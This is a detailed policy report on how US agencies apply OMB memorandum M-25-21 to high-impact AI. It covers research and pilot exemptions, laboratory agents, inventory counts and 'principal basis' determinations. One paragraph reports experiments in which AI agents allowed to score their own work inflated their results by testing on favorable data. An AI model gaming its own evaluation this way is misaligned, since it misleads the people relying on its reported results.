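Under M-25-21, OMB excludes AI that an agency uses to carry out basic or applied research, so the difference between the two has no effect. OMB defines basic research as "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge" about the foundations of phenomena, with no specific application in mind. Applied research is original investigation into how to meet "a specific practical aim or objective". A physicist who uses a model to study how tiny crystals pack together is doing basic research, but her work becomes applied if she is looking for a packing that would make a better light source.

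M-25-21 does not cover research with AI unless the purpose of the research is "to develop particular AI applications for agency use". For example, the memorandum would not apply to NASA scientists using a model to look for planets in telescope data, but it would apply to NASA engineers developing a model to schedule the agency's own antennas, even while the work was still research.

OMB does not explain why it excludes research, but DOE says a similar exclusion in its own generative AI policy is meant to avoid restricting the "rapid iteration cycles essential for scientific progress". That is a fair concern, since a team that changes its model every few days would struggle to keep an impact assessment current. Much research AI also makes no decisions about people. But OMB's exclusion depends only on the purpose of the work, so it covers dangerous experiments as well as harmless ones.

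Several of the 15 presumed high-impact categories describe laboratory work. One covers the "design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents", and another covers the testing of equipment that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. An agency considers these categories only after establishing that the AI is in scope, so they have no effect when the work is research. They still matter for an agency that transports chemicals, for example.

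Agencies have to list more research than they have to test. In its instructions for the 2025 inventory, OMB requires them to list research AI in any of three situations:

- they are developing an application for their own use;
- the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals;
- they have an approved agreement to move the AI into their operations.

M-25-21 itself makes an exception only for applications that the agency will use. A hospital study in which a model chooses which patients get extra checks might therefore have to be listed in the inventory but not have to follow the seven practices. Other rules on medical research would still protect those patients.

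DOE has widened the research exclusion in its generative AI policy. In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the department approved on 29 December, the exclusion had an exception like OMB's but slightly broader. The exception included applications for "our Nation's use" and named the Genesis Mission, a program to develop AI for science. A month later DOE reissued the policy without the exception, so it now excludes all basic and applied research. The department labeled this an administrative change, but the requirement that the chief AI officer approve high-impact generative AI tools before deployment no longer covers research to develop them.

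A department's policy can't narrow an OMB memorandum, so M-25-21 still applies when DOE does research to develop an application for its own use. But an employee who read only DOE's policy could easily conclude that the research was exempt.

### A laboratory agent that runs experiments

The research exclusion is becoming more important because DOE is paying for AI that carries out laboratory work. DOE Office of Science's *HR1 and FY 2025 AI Investments* lists awards for robot assistants at Argonne National Laboratory, humanoid robots at Brookhaven, and a test bed at Oak Ridge where several AI agents do science together. A March 2026 DOE Office of Science presentation describes an automated chemistry system that ran 180 rare-earth separation tests in 48 hours, and calls it a foundation for "fully self-driving labs".

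*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A user typed one request for an experiment on the magnets that produce the accelerator's X-rays. The agent looked up three days of records, wrote a script to move the magnets through their range, measured the beam at 30 points in each direction and plotted the results. Preparing the experiment took the agent a few minutes and would have taken several hours by hand.

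According to the paper, even a small mistake, such as a wrong magnet setting, can damage hardware or interrupt the beam. An interruption typically means at least 30 minutes of lost time and affects dozens of experiments at once. The Berkeley team therefore configured the agent so that an operator must approve anything that writes to the accelerator's control system.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) ran a team of agents at a similar facility at Brookhaven for more than 50 hours over three sessions. One agent operated the instrument, another analyzed the data, and another chose where to measure next. One scientist gave them general direction. The agents mapped two samples, each an orderly array of tiny crystals. The crystals in one sample were rods, and scientists hope to use films of such rods as sources of polarized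 light.

Mapping these samples with the Brookhaven agents was research, so M-25-21 probably did not cover it, whether the work was basic or applied. But the team was also developing and evaluating the agents, which a laboratory could later adopt for regular use. OMB does not say how to treat a project with two purposes. If the purpose of developing the agents counts, the exception might bring the project back into scope, at least if a laboratory's use is "agency use".

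The Berkeley agent raises a different problem, because Hellert and colleagues also recommend their design for routine operations. If an operator asked the agent to find out why the beam had failed and fix it, that would not be research, so the exclusion would no longer apply. The use might well be high-impact too, because OMB's definition covers significant effects on "high-value property". Yet the agent would have the same tools and could do the same damage as during an experiment. A laboratory that followed the text closely would have to decide which of the agent's tasks were in scope. Testing the agent once for both kinds of task would be simpler and safer.

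Operator approval is a real safeguard, and M-25-21 would require some form of human oversight if it applied. But approval can't replace testing, because it only works if the operator notices what is wrong with a script before approving it. At Brookhaven, Luthra and colleagues found that 59 to 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the messages, but the result suggests that catching errors often took more than one participant.

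In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents had to improve scientific models and were allowed to score their own work. The agents inflated their results, for example by testing on a favorable part of the data. This is closer to misalignment than to plain error, because the agents pursued a high score instead of a better model. An agency could use such agents for research without doing any of the tests in M-25-21.

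### Laboratories that are not agencies

Even when a national laboratory's AI is not research, the rules may not apply to it, because the statutory definition of "agency" leaves out government-owned, contractor-operated facilities. DOE has 17 national laboratories, so this exclusion could cover a great deal of AI.

How much the statutory exclusion leaves out depends on which of a laboratory's AI uses are on an agency's behalf, since M-25-21 still covers those. On a broad reading, nearly everything a national laboratory does is on DOE's behalf, since the department owns the facility and pays for most of the work, so the statute would exclude very little. On a narrow reading, M-25-21 covers a laboratory's AI only when the laboratory is doing a specific job for the department, such as developing software for headquarters. An agent that the laboratory built to run its own accelerator would then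 be out of scope, whether or not the agent was doing research.

DOE's documents support both readings. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes national laboratories as "non-governmental entities" and excludes them from the decisions of the department's AI governance board. The department's generative AI policy covers its staff at laboratory sites and refers contractors to existing rules, including "Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directives". One of those directives, M-25-21, defines "agency" in a way that excludes the facilities where these contractors work.

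Yet the laboratories' uses appear in the department's inventory, which DOE says complies with M-25-21. They include two assistants at Oak Ridge and a search tool at Los Alamos for which the department recorded a waiver. A waiver would be unnecessary if DOE thought the memorandum didn't apply to the laboratory. DOE therefore most likely treats the laboratories as covered, at least for reporting. But the memorandum's text doesn't clearly require this, so DOE could change its practice.

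DOE could also require the seven practices through its laboratory contracts, even if M-25-21 does not apply to the laboratories. Its directives already bind Berkeley Lab this way. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) explains that the department set out to revise or cancel about 58 directives, 34 of which are in the laboratory's operating contract. It is unclear whether any laboratory's contract includes the seven practices.

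Whichever reading is right, DOE depends on people to report the AI they use. Its compliance plan describes a process "based on self-reporting", in which headquarters works with the owner of each use to decide whether it is high-impact. The department also checks AI when it reviews technology purchases. An agent built by laboratory staff might not involve a purchase large enough for headquarters to review, so DOE might never learn about it unless they reported it.

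### NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425

NASA's public AI inventory grew sharply when the agency started listing research and development uses that it had previously left out. NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, more than any agency except the Department of Health and Human Services, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that no major change in strategy or actual use had caused the increase.

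If Dooren is right, the 2024 inventory listed only about 4 percent of what NASA now reports. Anyone who used the earlier figure to judge how much the agency relied on AI would have badly underestimated it, even if NASA had followed the reporting rules as it understood them. DOE's count has also changed with the definition of research. It rose in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer guidance on what counted as research and development, fell in 2024, and more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

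These changes make government-wide growth hard to measure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses, 105 percent more than the 1,757 it gives for 2024. FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70 percent, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. The two outlets apparently used different versions of the 2024 count. On FedScoop's figures, NASA's 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the growth. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses, so better reporting by NASA does not explain the whole increase.

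It is unclear why NASA listed so much research when M-25-21 excludes it. OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they were unsure, and some of the projects may be applications NASA intends to use itself. On its *AI Inventory* page, NASA describes many of the activities as in formulation or development. Agencies use OMB's form to report each use's stage and whether it is high-impact, but not whether they consider it excluded research. Readers therefore can't tell which of the 425 uses NASA believes M-25-21 covers.

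The longer list has barely changed what NASA has to test, because only one use on it is high-impact. Dooren said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of NASA's AI in research instead of operations. This explanation is reasonable, and it means a low count of high-impact uses can reflect caution as well as avoidance. She also said that every use had been through an impact assessment, and that NASA had flagged three as potentially high-impact before deciding they did not qualify.

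If NASA assessed all its uses, it did far more than M-25-21 requires, but the assessments may not have included everything on OMB's list. After the April 2026 deadline, NASA reported that it had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use, although OMB makes that review part of the impact assessment.

### The pilot exemption

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the seven practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must also track the certification, let people opt in or out when possible, and still apply the practices where practicable.

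OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's scale or duration, so a chief AI officer could certify as limited either a six-week trial in two clinics or a two-year trial in every clinic in a state. OMB's inventory instructions don't clarify this much. They define a pilot as a use that an agency has deployed in "a limited test or pilot capacity", and refer readers to the paragraph of M-25-21 on waivers instead of the one on pilots.

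The last condition is also hard to interpret, because it exempts a pilot from the practices provided that the agency follows them where it can. A strict reading would excuse the pilot only from practices that are impracticable, so an agency that could have tested the system but didn't would lose the exemption. Under a looser reading, the agency can decide for itself what is practicable and skip the rest. M-25-21 does not require the agency to record its reasons, so outsiders would have trouble telling which reading it had followed.

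There is a good case for some exemption. Agencies are supposed to base their testing on expected real-world outcomes, and they often can't learn how people will use a tool until some of them have tried it. A small trial with willing participants can also prevent a much larger failure. But the public has little way to check that a pilot is small. OMB's inventory form has a field for a pilot's start date, but none for its planned end date, the number of people it affects or whether the chief AI officer certified it.

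OMB's inventory includes nine questions about risk management, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. They apply only to high-impact uses that are "fully deployed". Agencies don't have to answer them for pilots or for pre-deployment systems, which are still being developed or acquired. FedScoop reports that most uses in the 2025 inventory were at one of these two stages.

An agency must finish testing and the impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, so keeping the system in pre-deployment only postpones that work. Running it as a pilot, however, lets real people use it before the agency has done the work.

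DOE has set tighter limits on its own generative AI pilots. High-impact pilots may not involve sensitive data or critical operations, which would probably rule out the Berkeley agent when it controls the accelerator. The agent would also fit badly with OMB's opt-out condition, because a research team using the accelerator's beam could avoid the agent only by giving up its experiment. DOE's policy is weaker than OMB's on this point, since it calls for telling participants about the pilot and letting them comment but does not mention opting out.

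### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

These differences in stage became important on 3 April 2026, when agencies had to stop any non-compliant high-impact use unless it had a waiver or was an exempt pilot. FedScoop surveyed 28 agencies and found that their responses varied. The table shows the position when FedScoop published the results later that month.

| Agency | What it did or reported | What remained unresolved |
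|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine risk management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | What the tests found |
| State | Retired a high-impact pilot | No information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements | Monitoring and independent review of its one high-impact use |
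| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Energy | Relabeled two Oak Ridge assistants as not high-impact | Did not respond to FedScoop |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued all non-compliant uses | How many uses it had stopped |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate anything | Its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
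| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | Whether that was correct |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond | Whether they had complied |

The missing information in the last row is a bigger problem than it looks, because a few departments have most of the high-impact uses. High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 inventory. Most were at Veterans Affairs, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. Two of those four departments had posted no update, and Energy did not answer questions about its changes. The evidence that agencies met the deadline therefore comes largely from Veterans Affairs.

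Some agencies also seem to have kept using systems that did not fully comply. The clearest example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which said it was still checking its uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions". It is less clear whether the State Department's missing information on appeals means it failed to comply, because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate". NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that two of them were unfinished. Agencies can't easily blame a lack of notice because, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out, they had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024.

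### Stopped systems and relabeled systems

Veterans Affairs had the most to do, with 90 deployed high-impact uses. These included tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams, where an error could delay a cancer diagnosis. About 3,600 uses were counted in total, and 12 percent of them, or roughly 430, were high-impact. If more than half of those belong to Veterans Affairs, it has over 200, so the deployed ones are probably less than half of its total. Most of the others would be in pre-deployment or pilots, where the nine fields don't apply.

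A completed field is also limited evidence, because an agency can fill it in by reporting that work is still in progress, as NASA did. Seven of the nine fields are multiple choice, including those on whether the agency has tested the system and completed an impact assessment. Another requires a written account of the potential impacts, and the last covers the steps the agency took to consult users and the public. A "yes" on testing does not show what the agency measured or how well the system performed.

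Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on federal AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs' 2024 inventory gave more detail about how it protected veterans than the consolidated 2025 inventory did. She said the department might still be taking the same care without publishing it. The sections that the department added around the deadline may address part of her criticism.

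The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew are the best evidence that the rule stopped untested systems. If clinicians no longer use them, the department did what OMB required. Any that it moved back to pre-deployment will need testing and an impact assessment before they return to use. The department completed the fields for 90 systems, and if it had been trying to avoid that work, it would probably have moved more than four. Still, the inventory change doesn't prove that the four had failed a requirement, and the department might have retired some of them anyway.

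State's case is weaker evidence. The use it retired was a pilot, which could have continued without the seven practices if the chief AI officer had certified it. A State spokesperson also told FedScoop that the department had not decommissioned any AI uses, although OMB defines a retired use as one whose development or use has been discontinued. Perhaps the pilot ended on schedule, regardless of the deadline, and the department did not consider that decommissioning.

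The Environmental Protection Agency and DOE fit the more pessimistic reading, in which an agency relabels a system and no longer has to test it. Together they relabeled three uses, and nothing in the rules then required them to stop using those systems. Either agency could be right about a particular system, since software that files records may have little influence on decisions. But both changed their labels around the time the original ones would have required more work. The consolidated inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that agencies justified many of these determinations by saying the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

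Both probably happened, though the survey does not show which was more common. The known cases are five withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and State, an unspecified number at Labor, and three relabelings. With so few known cases, information from the departments that reported nothing could easily change the comparison.

Later inventories may not settle the question either. Agencies can drop a retired use after listing it for one year. OMB requires agencies to give each use a unique identification number but lets them omit the numbers from their public inventories. FedScoop reports that some agencies don't maintain the numbers. If Veterans Affairs brought back one of the four systems under a different name, people outside the department might not recognize it.

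## Health and Human Services: two high-impact uses among nearly 450

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and DOE took systems out of the high-impact category by deciding that they did not belong there. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is a better place to see how officials make such decisions, because it has published its reasons for some of them. HHS runs Medicare and Medicaid, approves drugs, funds medical research and cares for migrant children who are without their parents. In 2025 it listed nearly 450 uses of AI, more than any other agency, but it labeled only two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*

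The low count could be correct. Much of HHS's work is research, regulation and paperwork, and an AI tool can help with that work without being a principal basis for a decision about anyone. FedScoop could not tell from the inventory whether HHS had misclassified any uses, and HHS did not answer its questions.

### How a determination works

One of HHS's determinations concerns ACF Horizons, a tool at its Office of Refugee Resettlement. When the government separates a child from a parent or guardian, Customs and Border Protection must send the office certain information about the adult. It arrives as free text, sometimes with required details missing, and staff used to track it by hand. The tool, which involves the data company Palantir, extracts the facts and checks for gaps so that staff can follow up sooner. FedScoop describes it as an agentic system.

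HHS labeled the tool safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Under M-25-21, a finding like this involves five steps:

1. A use falls into one of the 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. HHS accepted that ACF Horizons did.
2. An "appropriate agency official" decides that the use does not meet the definition and writes down why. HHS's reason was that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its output is not a principal basis for a decision.
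3. The official sends this document to the chief AI officer. OMB requires the official to notify the officer, not to get the officer's approval.
4. The chief AI officer keeps a central record of determinations and can reverse any of them at any time.
5. OMB can ask to see the determination, and the agency publishes a summary of it.

The official who decides whether a use is high-impact might work in the office that wants the tool. OMB tells agency heads to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify and accept the risks of AI. Someone close to the work probably knows best how staff use a system's output. But if the use were found to be high-impact, that person's office might have to do the testing, which would give it a reason to find otherwise.

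Agencies can add their own checks. At the Department of Labor, the chief AI officer's staff analyze each use with the office responsible for it. Civil rights, privacy, legal and other offices then review the findings. If the chief AI officer's staff and the responsible office can't agree, the department does not authorize the use.

HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes no comparable procedure. Its section headed "Determinations of Presumed High-Impact AI" covers only how the acting chief AI officer will handle high-impact uses, by certifying a waiver, pausing the use or stopping it. HHS expected to spend fiscal year 2026 developing metrics for identifying high-impact uses. Its 2025 inventory was due in January 2026, so officials may have classified hundreds of uses before they had a common standard.

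### What changed from M-24-10

Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer would have had to make the finding on ACF Horizons personally, and send OMB the evidence.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | The chief AI officer, who could not delegate it | "An appropriate agency official" |
| What it must rest on | A documented risk assessment of the specific system in its context | Written documentation, with no risk assessment required |
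| What OMB receives | The scope, justification and supporting evidence, within 30 days of making or changing a finding | The determination, on request or on a fixed schedule, depending on the passage |
| Later review | Reassessment after significant changes, and certification every year | None required, though the chief AI officer may revisit the finding |
| What the public receives | A summary and justification | A summary and justification |

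OMB kept the yearly certification and reassessment for waivers but dropped them for determinations. If HHS later extended ACF Horizons to also recommend which families to contact first, the tool might meet the definition of high-impact AI, but M-25-21 does not specifically direct anyone to reopen the earlier determination.

The fixed schedule for reporting determinations may be a drafting error. It appears only in OMB's table of deadlines, which cites a paragraph that covers only waivers. The main text requires a report on determinations only "upon request". M-24-10 required reports on both waivers and determinations, so the table's mention of determinations may be left over from those older rules.

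OMB has since followed the looser version. In its 2025 instructions, it told agencies to report each waiver within 30 days but set no such deadline for determinations. OMB still learns of determinations because agencies' inventories separately label uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. But it no longer automatically receives the evidence behind them, so it would have to choose which determinations to question.

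### The two labeled uses and the four demoted ones

Both of HHS's high-impact uses check people's identities. One would use computer vision to vet adults applying to care for an unaccompanied child, by confirming that the same person appears at every stage. The other, iVeri-Fi, belongs to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. According to its entry, it will "make the adjudication decision" using rules for proving identity remotely, but FedScoop could not determine which decision this meant.

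HHS lists both uses as pre-deployment, so it did not have to answer OMB's nine risk-management questions for anything in its inventory. Yet a contractor started using iVeri-Fi in 2024, according to the same entry, and the tool is already part of a system that supports eligibility workers. If the contractor was using iVeri-Fi to make real decisions on HHS's behalf, the tool was subject to the April 2026 deadline unless HHS had certified it as a pilot or waived the requirements. The pre-deployment label could be right if the contractor was only testing the tool.

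HHS reported 271 uses in 2024 and labeled four of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The four were a tool for sorting reports about children's safety, two tools for reviewing applications to programs for health workers, and ACF Horizons. By 2025 the department's inventory had grown by about two-thirds, but none of the four had a high-impact label.

Most agencies' labels were more stable than HHS's. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of those that agencies flagged as risky in 2024, 175, or 85 percent, were still high-impact in 2025, and 32 were not. Four uses are too few to show that HHS follows a different policy, but it is unusual enough for all four to lose the label to justify examining why.

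### Two uses tested against OMB's categories

The refugee office receives hundreds of "notice of concern" forms a day about the safety of children it has released from its care, and has a backlog because it doesn't have enough staff to review them. In 2024 HHS listed an AI tool that would review the forms and recommend which ones staff should handle first. FedScoop reports that the 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a new name, but that entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS presumed this use to be high-impact and then determined that it was not.

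OMB's health category covers medical devices, the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients, and certain decisions about health insurance. It does not fit well, because the forms are about children's safety at home, not their medical care. The benefits category, which covers applications for critical federal services and decisions on whether people remain eligible, does not fit well either, because nobody is applying for anything. But OMB's list is not exhaustive, and the definition of high-impact AI includes significant effects on "human health and safety".

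The version that ranked the forms would probably meet that definition. If it put a report of abuse near the bottom, a child could stay in danger longer, and the ranking would be a main reason for the delay. HHS has a better case for the version that only extracts data, as long as staff still read the original forms. If they rely on the extracted data and the tool leaves out an injury, they could make the wrong decision without knowing anything was missing. HHS's published reason does not cover how staff use the output. It is also unclear whether HHS removed the ranking, which would have made the tool safer, or only stopped mentioning it.

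HHS has a weaker case for Scholarship Insight, a generative AI tool that would review essays from applicants for the National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps scholarships. HHS plans to train it to "do the first cut at scoring". The health category doesn't apply because the applicants are not patients, but the benefits category covers the "adjudication of" requests for critical federal benefits. OMB gives loans as an example, and a scholarship is at least comparable. OMB's definition also lists access to education among the interests it protects.

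The answer then depends on how HHS uses the scores. If people read and score every essay themselves, the AI's score might have little influence. But if a low score ends an application before anyone has read the essay, the score is plainly a principal basis for the rejection. HHS did not list the tool as presumed high-impact, so it treated the use as needing no written determination. It may have considered a scholarship not "critical" enough for the category, or read the presumption literally, as covering only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision. The tool was still in pre-deployment, so HHS could correct the label before the AI scored any real applications.

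### Why the count is so low

Determinations explain only a small part of HHS's low count. FedScoop counts 13 "additional" entries that HHS presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. The total could be 13 or 15, depending on whether that number includes the refugee office's two tools. Either total is about an eighth of the 110 such entries across the government. HHS also has about an eighth of all reported AI uses, so its number of determinations is not unusual for its size.

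Even if HHS had kept the high-impact label on all of these uses, less than 4 percent of its inventory would be high-impact, compared with 12 percent across the government. Most of the difference comes from about 430 uses for which HHS recorded no presumption. HHS did not need to make a written finding for these uses, so outsiders have even less to examine than they do for the determinations.

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she was surprised that HHS did not have more high-impact uses, because OMB's rules have "a category in high-impact built for them". Brookings counts 89 uses that support health and medical services at HHS and 166 at Veterans Affairs. But Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while HHS mostly pays for care, regulates it or funds research, and treats patients on a smaller scale, for example through the Indian Health Service. A model that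 helps staff search studies of a new drug might count as a medical use without affecting any patient's treatment.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more suspicious. He asked whether HHS's use of "principal basis" was a faithful reading of the definition or "an opportunistic reading", and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long. His suspicion is reasonable for tools like Scholarship Insight, but his criticism of the justifications doesn't apply to the 430 or so uses that never needed one. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made the broader point that agencies don't publish their full analyses, so nobody outside can check them. This also makes it hard for HHS to dispel suspicion, even if all its labels are right.

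### High-impact uses across the government

Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact in OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025, or 12.3 percent of the total, according to Brookings. In 2024 they labeled 351 uses rights-impacting or safety-impacting, or 16.5 percent. NASA's long list of research uses explains part of the fall in share, since the 2025 figure would be about 14 percent without it.

The table combines figures from Government Executive (2026), FedScoop and Brookings. Numbers marked "about" for individual departments are estimates based on published percentages.

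| Agency | AI uses in 2025 | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | About 365 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | About 315 | About 113 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | About 240 | About 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | Fewer than Homeland Security | Under 17% |
| Health and Human Services | Nearly 450 | 2 | Under 0.5% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All reporting agencies | About 3,600 | 445 | 12.3% |

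Veterans Affairs has slightly under half of all high-impact uses, not the majority that FedScoop reported. Together with Justice and Homeland Security, it has more than four-fifths. Some agencies can't be compared. The Commerce Department, for instance, left the high-impact category out of its inventory.

Differences in mission explain some of the variation, but agencies also seem to apply the definition differently. The uses Veterans Affairs considers high-impact include a tool that summarizes clinical data and a call center voice bot, according to Government Executive. HHS decided that a tool that extracts facts from reports about children's safety was not high-impact. There could be good reasons for treating these tools differently, since a doctor might rely on a clinical summary when choosing a treatment. Still, Veterans Affairs could plausibly have labeled HHS's tool high-impact, and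 HHS could plausibly have decided that the voice bot was not.

Like HHS, the Justice Department has demoted a use that involves sorting reports of danger, machine learning that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. It is one of nine Justice law enforcement uses among the 32 demotions that Brookings found. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB wrote "a principal basis" in both memoranda, which allows a decision to have more than one. An agency that reads "a" as "the" will exempt more systems than OMB's wording supports. Eight uses moved the other way, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

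Agencies also don't always disclose how they manage the risks of uses they label high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. That figure may not account for what Veterans Affairs added around the April deadline, which would lower it considerably.

### The EPA's records system

The EPA published its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026 and a revised version on 7 April, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The revision, posted four days after the deadline for the seven practices, changed an AI-powered records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, FedScoop reports.

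The EPA may have been too cautious in February. But records management is not one of OMB's 15 categories, so the EPA could probably remove the high-impact label from its records system, and with it the duty to test, without writing a determination, notifying its chief AI officer or publishing a reason. HHS, by contrast, had to explain why ACF Horizons was not high-impact.

### Who has published determinations

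There does not appear to be an official count of how many agencies have published the summaries of determinations that M-25-21 requires. The closest figure, the 110 entries in the consolidated inventory, counts individual uses rather than agencies. HHS published reasons for at least two of its determinations. These reasons may be enough to comply, because OMB sets no minimum length for a summary.

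OMB has contributed to the uncertainty. In M-25-21 it gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, and promised detailed instructions. Its instructions for 2025 explain how to publish summaries of waivers but not of determinations. They include a multiple-choice question on whether each use is high-impact, but no field for the reasons behind a determination. An agency could therefore complete the inventory as instructed without publishing the justification that M-25-21 requires.

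The gap is wider for uses that agencies withhold from their public inventories. If a chief AI officer has waived a requirement for one of these uses, the agency must still count the waiver in a published total. OMB's instructions have no equivalent rule for determinations, so an official could exempt a withheld use without the public learning that a determination exists.

M-25-21 requires agencies with no active determinations or waivers to say so publicly. An agency that has published neither summaries nor such a statement has probably missed the requirement, but the public can't tell whether it exempted no systems or exempted some without disclosing them.

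## The personnel office's 2026 memo on AI in hiring

HHS's determinations rested on the undefined phrase "principal basis". The most detailed official interpretation of the phrase appears to come from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent this interpretation to agency heads on 27 August 2026 in a memo titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

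Federal employment decisions are among the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Kupor nevertheless concludes that four uses are generally not high-impact: writing job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, reviewing files before an offer, and assessing hiring metrics.

Kupor describes these conclusions as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, not as official OMB determinations. If the memo and M-25-21 conflict, M-25-21 prevails.

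### Agencies that OPM considers too cautious

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explains the purpose of the memo in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He writes that agencies were being "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames their incentives, because a personnel employee who tries an AI tool risks being accused of misusing it, while the benefits of faster hiring go to someone else in the agency. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, and OPM's target is 80.

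Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, worked at OMB under Biden and agrees with much of this. In Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026), he says agencies have learned to wait for OPM's permission even when they are free to experiment. He calls OPM's effort to clarify what falls outside the high-risk category "quite a good impulse".

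Starr says OPM learned about the problem by talking with agencies, but he doesn't say how many were too cautious or which tools they delayed. The 110 determinations in agencies' 2025 inventories suggest that, across the government, agencies have shown little reluctance to use the "principal basis" argument, though personnel offices could still be more timid than others. It is also unclear how much the seven practices contribute to the 87 days. Agencies do most of the testing before they deploy a tool, so testing delays the tool's introduction more than it delays each hire.

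### The argument from independent review

Almost any decision to hire or reject someone has a significant effect on access to employment, which is one of the interests in OMB's definition. Whether a hiring tool is high-impact therefore depends mainly on the "principal basis" test. Kupor argues roughly as follows:

1. To find the principal basis for a decision, an agency should look for whatever in fact supplies its justification.
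2. Suppose an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic of the decision and then adopts the work that AI helped to produce.
3. The official's own review and reasoning now justify the decision.
4. The AI's output is therefore generally not a principal basis for it, and the use is not high-impact.

Starr gives the example of checking whether an applicant meets a job's minimum qualifications. An AI tool highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, and an official considers the whole application. If the job requires two years of accounting experience, the applicant qualifies because she worked as an accountant for two years, and the highlighting only helped the official find that out faster.

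Kupor says his argument is consistent with OMB's rule in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, because the presence of a human alone does not take a use out of the category. The human has to do enough work to justify the decision without relying on the AI's answer. An official who approves every recommendation after a glance formally oversees the system, but the AI's output still supplies the justification, so Kupor would treat that use as high-impact.

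The distinction is sound, and it makes the memo stricter than it appears from the headline conclusions. But a tool's status then depends on how carefully people work. Two offices could use the same résumé screener under the same written procedure, and only the office whose staff stopped reading the résumés would have a high-impact use. An office's use could also become high-impact during a busy month, without anyone changing the software or filing a new document.

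A harder problem is that the evidence that justifies a decision may not be what caused it. Most applications contain evidence both for and against hiring the person, so an official who has seen the AI's recommendation can usually find honest support for it in the file. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, summarizes an earlier experiment in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. In real hiring, an official might have found a reasonable explanation in the file for each of those choices.

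Kupor partly addresses this in the memo's appendix. For most uses that evaluate applicants, he adds the condition that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves". This condition tests what caused the decision, and it is much harder to meet because one file can't show whether an official would have decided the same way without the AI. The agency would need officials to decide some cases without the AI and compare the results, which is close to the testing it can skip when it finds a use "not high-impact".

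The argument also overlooks that the phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. Kupor quotes the phrase correctly, but he reasons as if an official's independent justification means the AI's output can't be a principal basis. Both could be, for example when AI chooses which applications an official reads and the official then chooses among them.

### How OPM sorts the tasks

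Kupor applies the test to seven groups of tasks. Two of them involve a crediting plan, which is the scoring guide an agency adopts for rating applicants.

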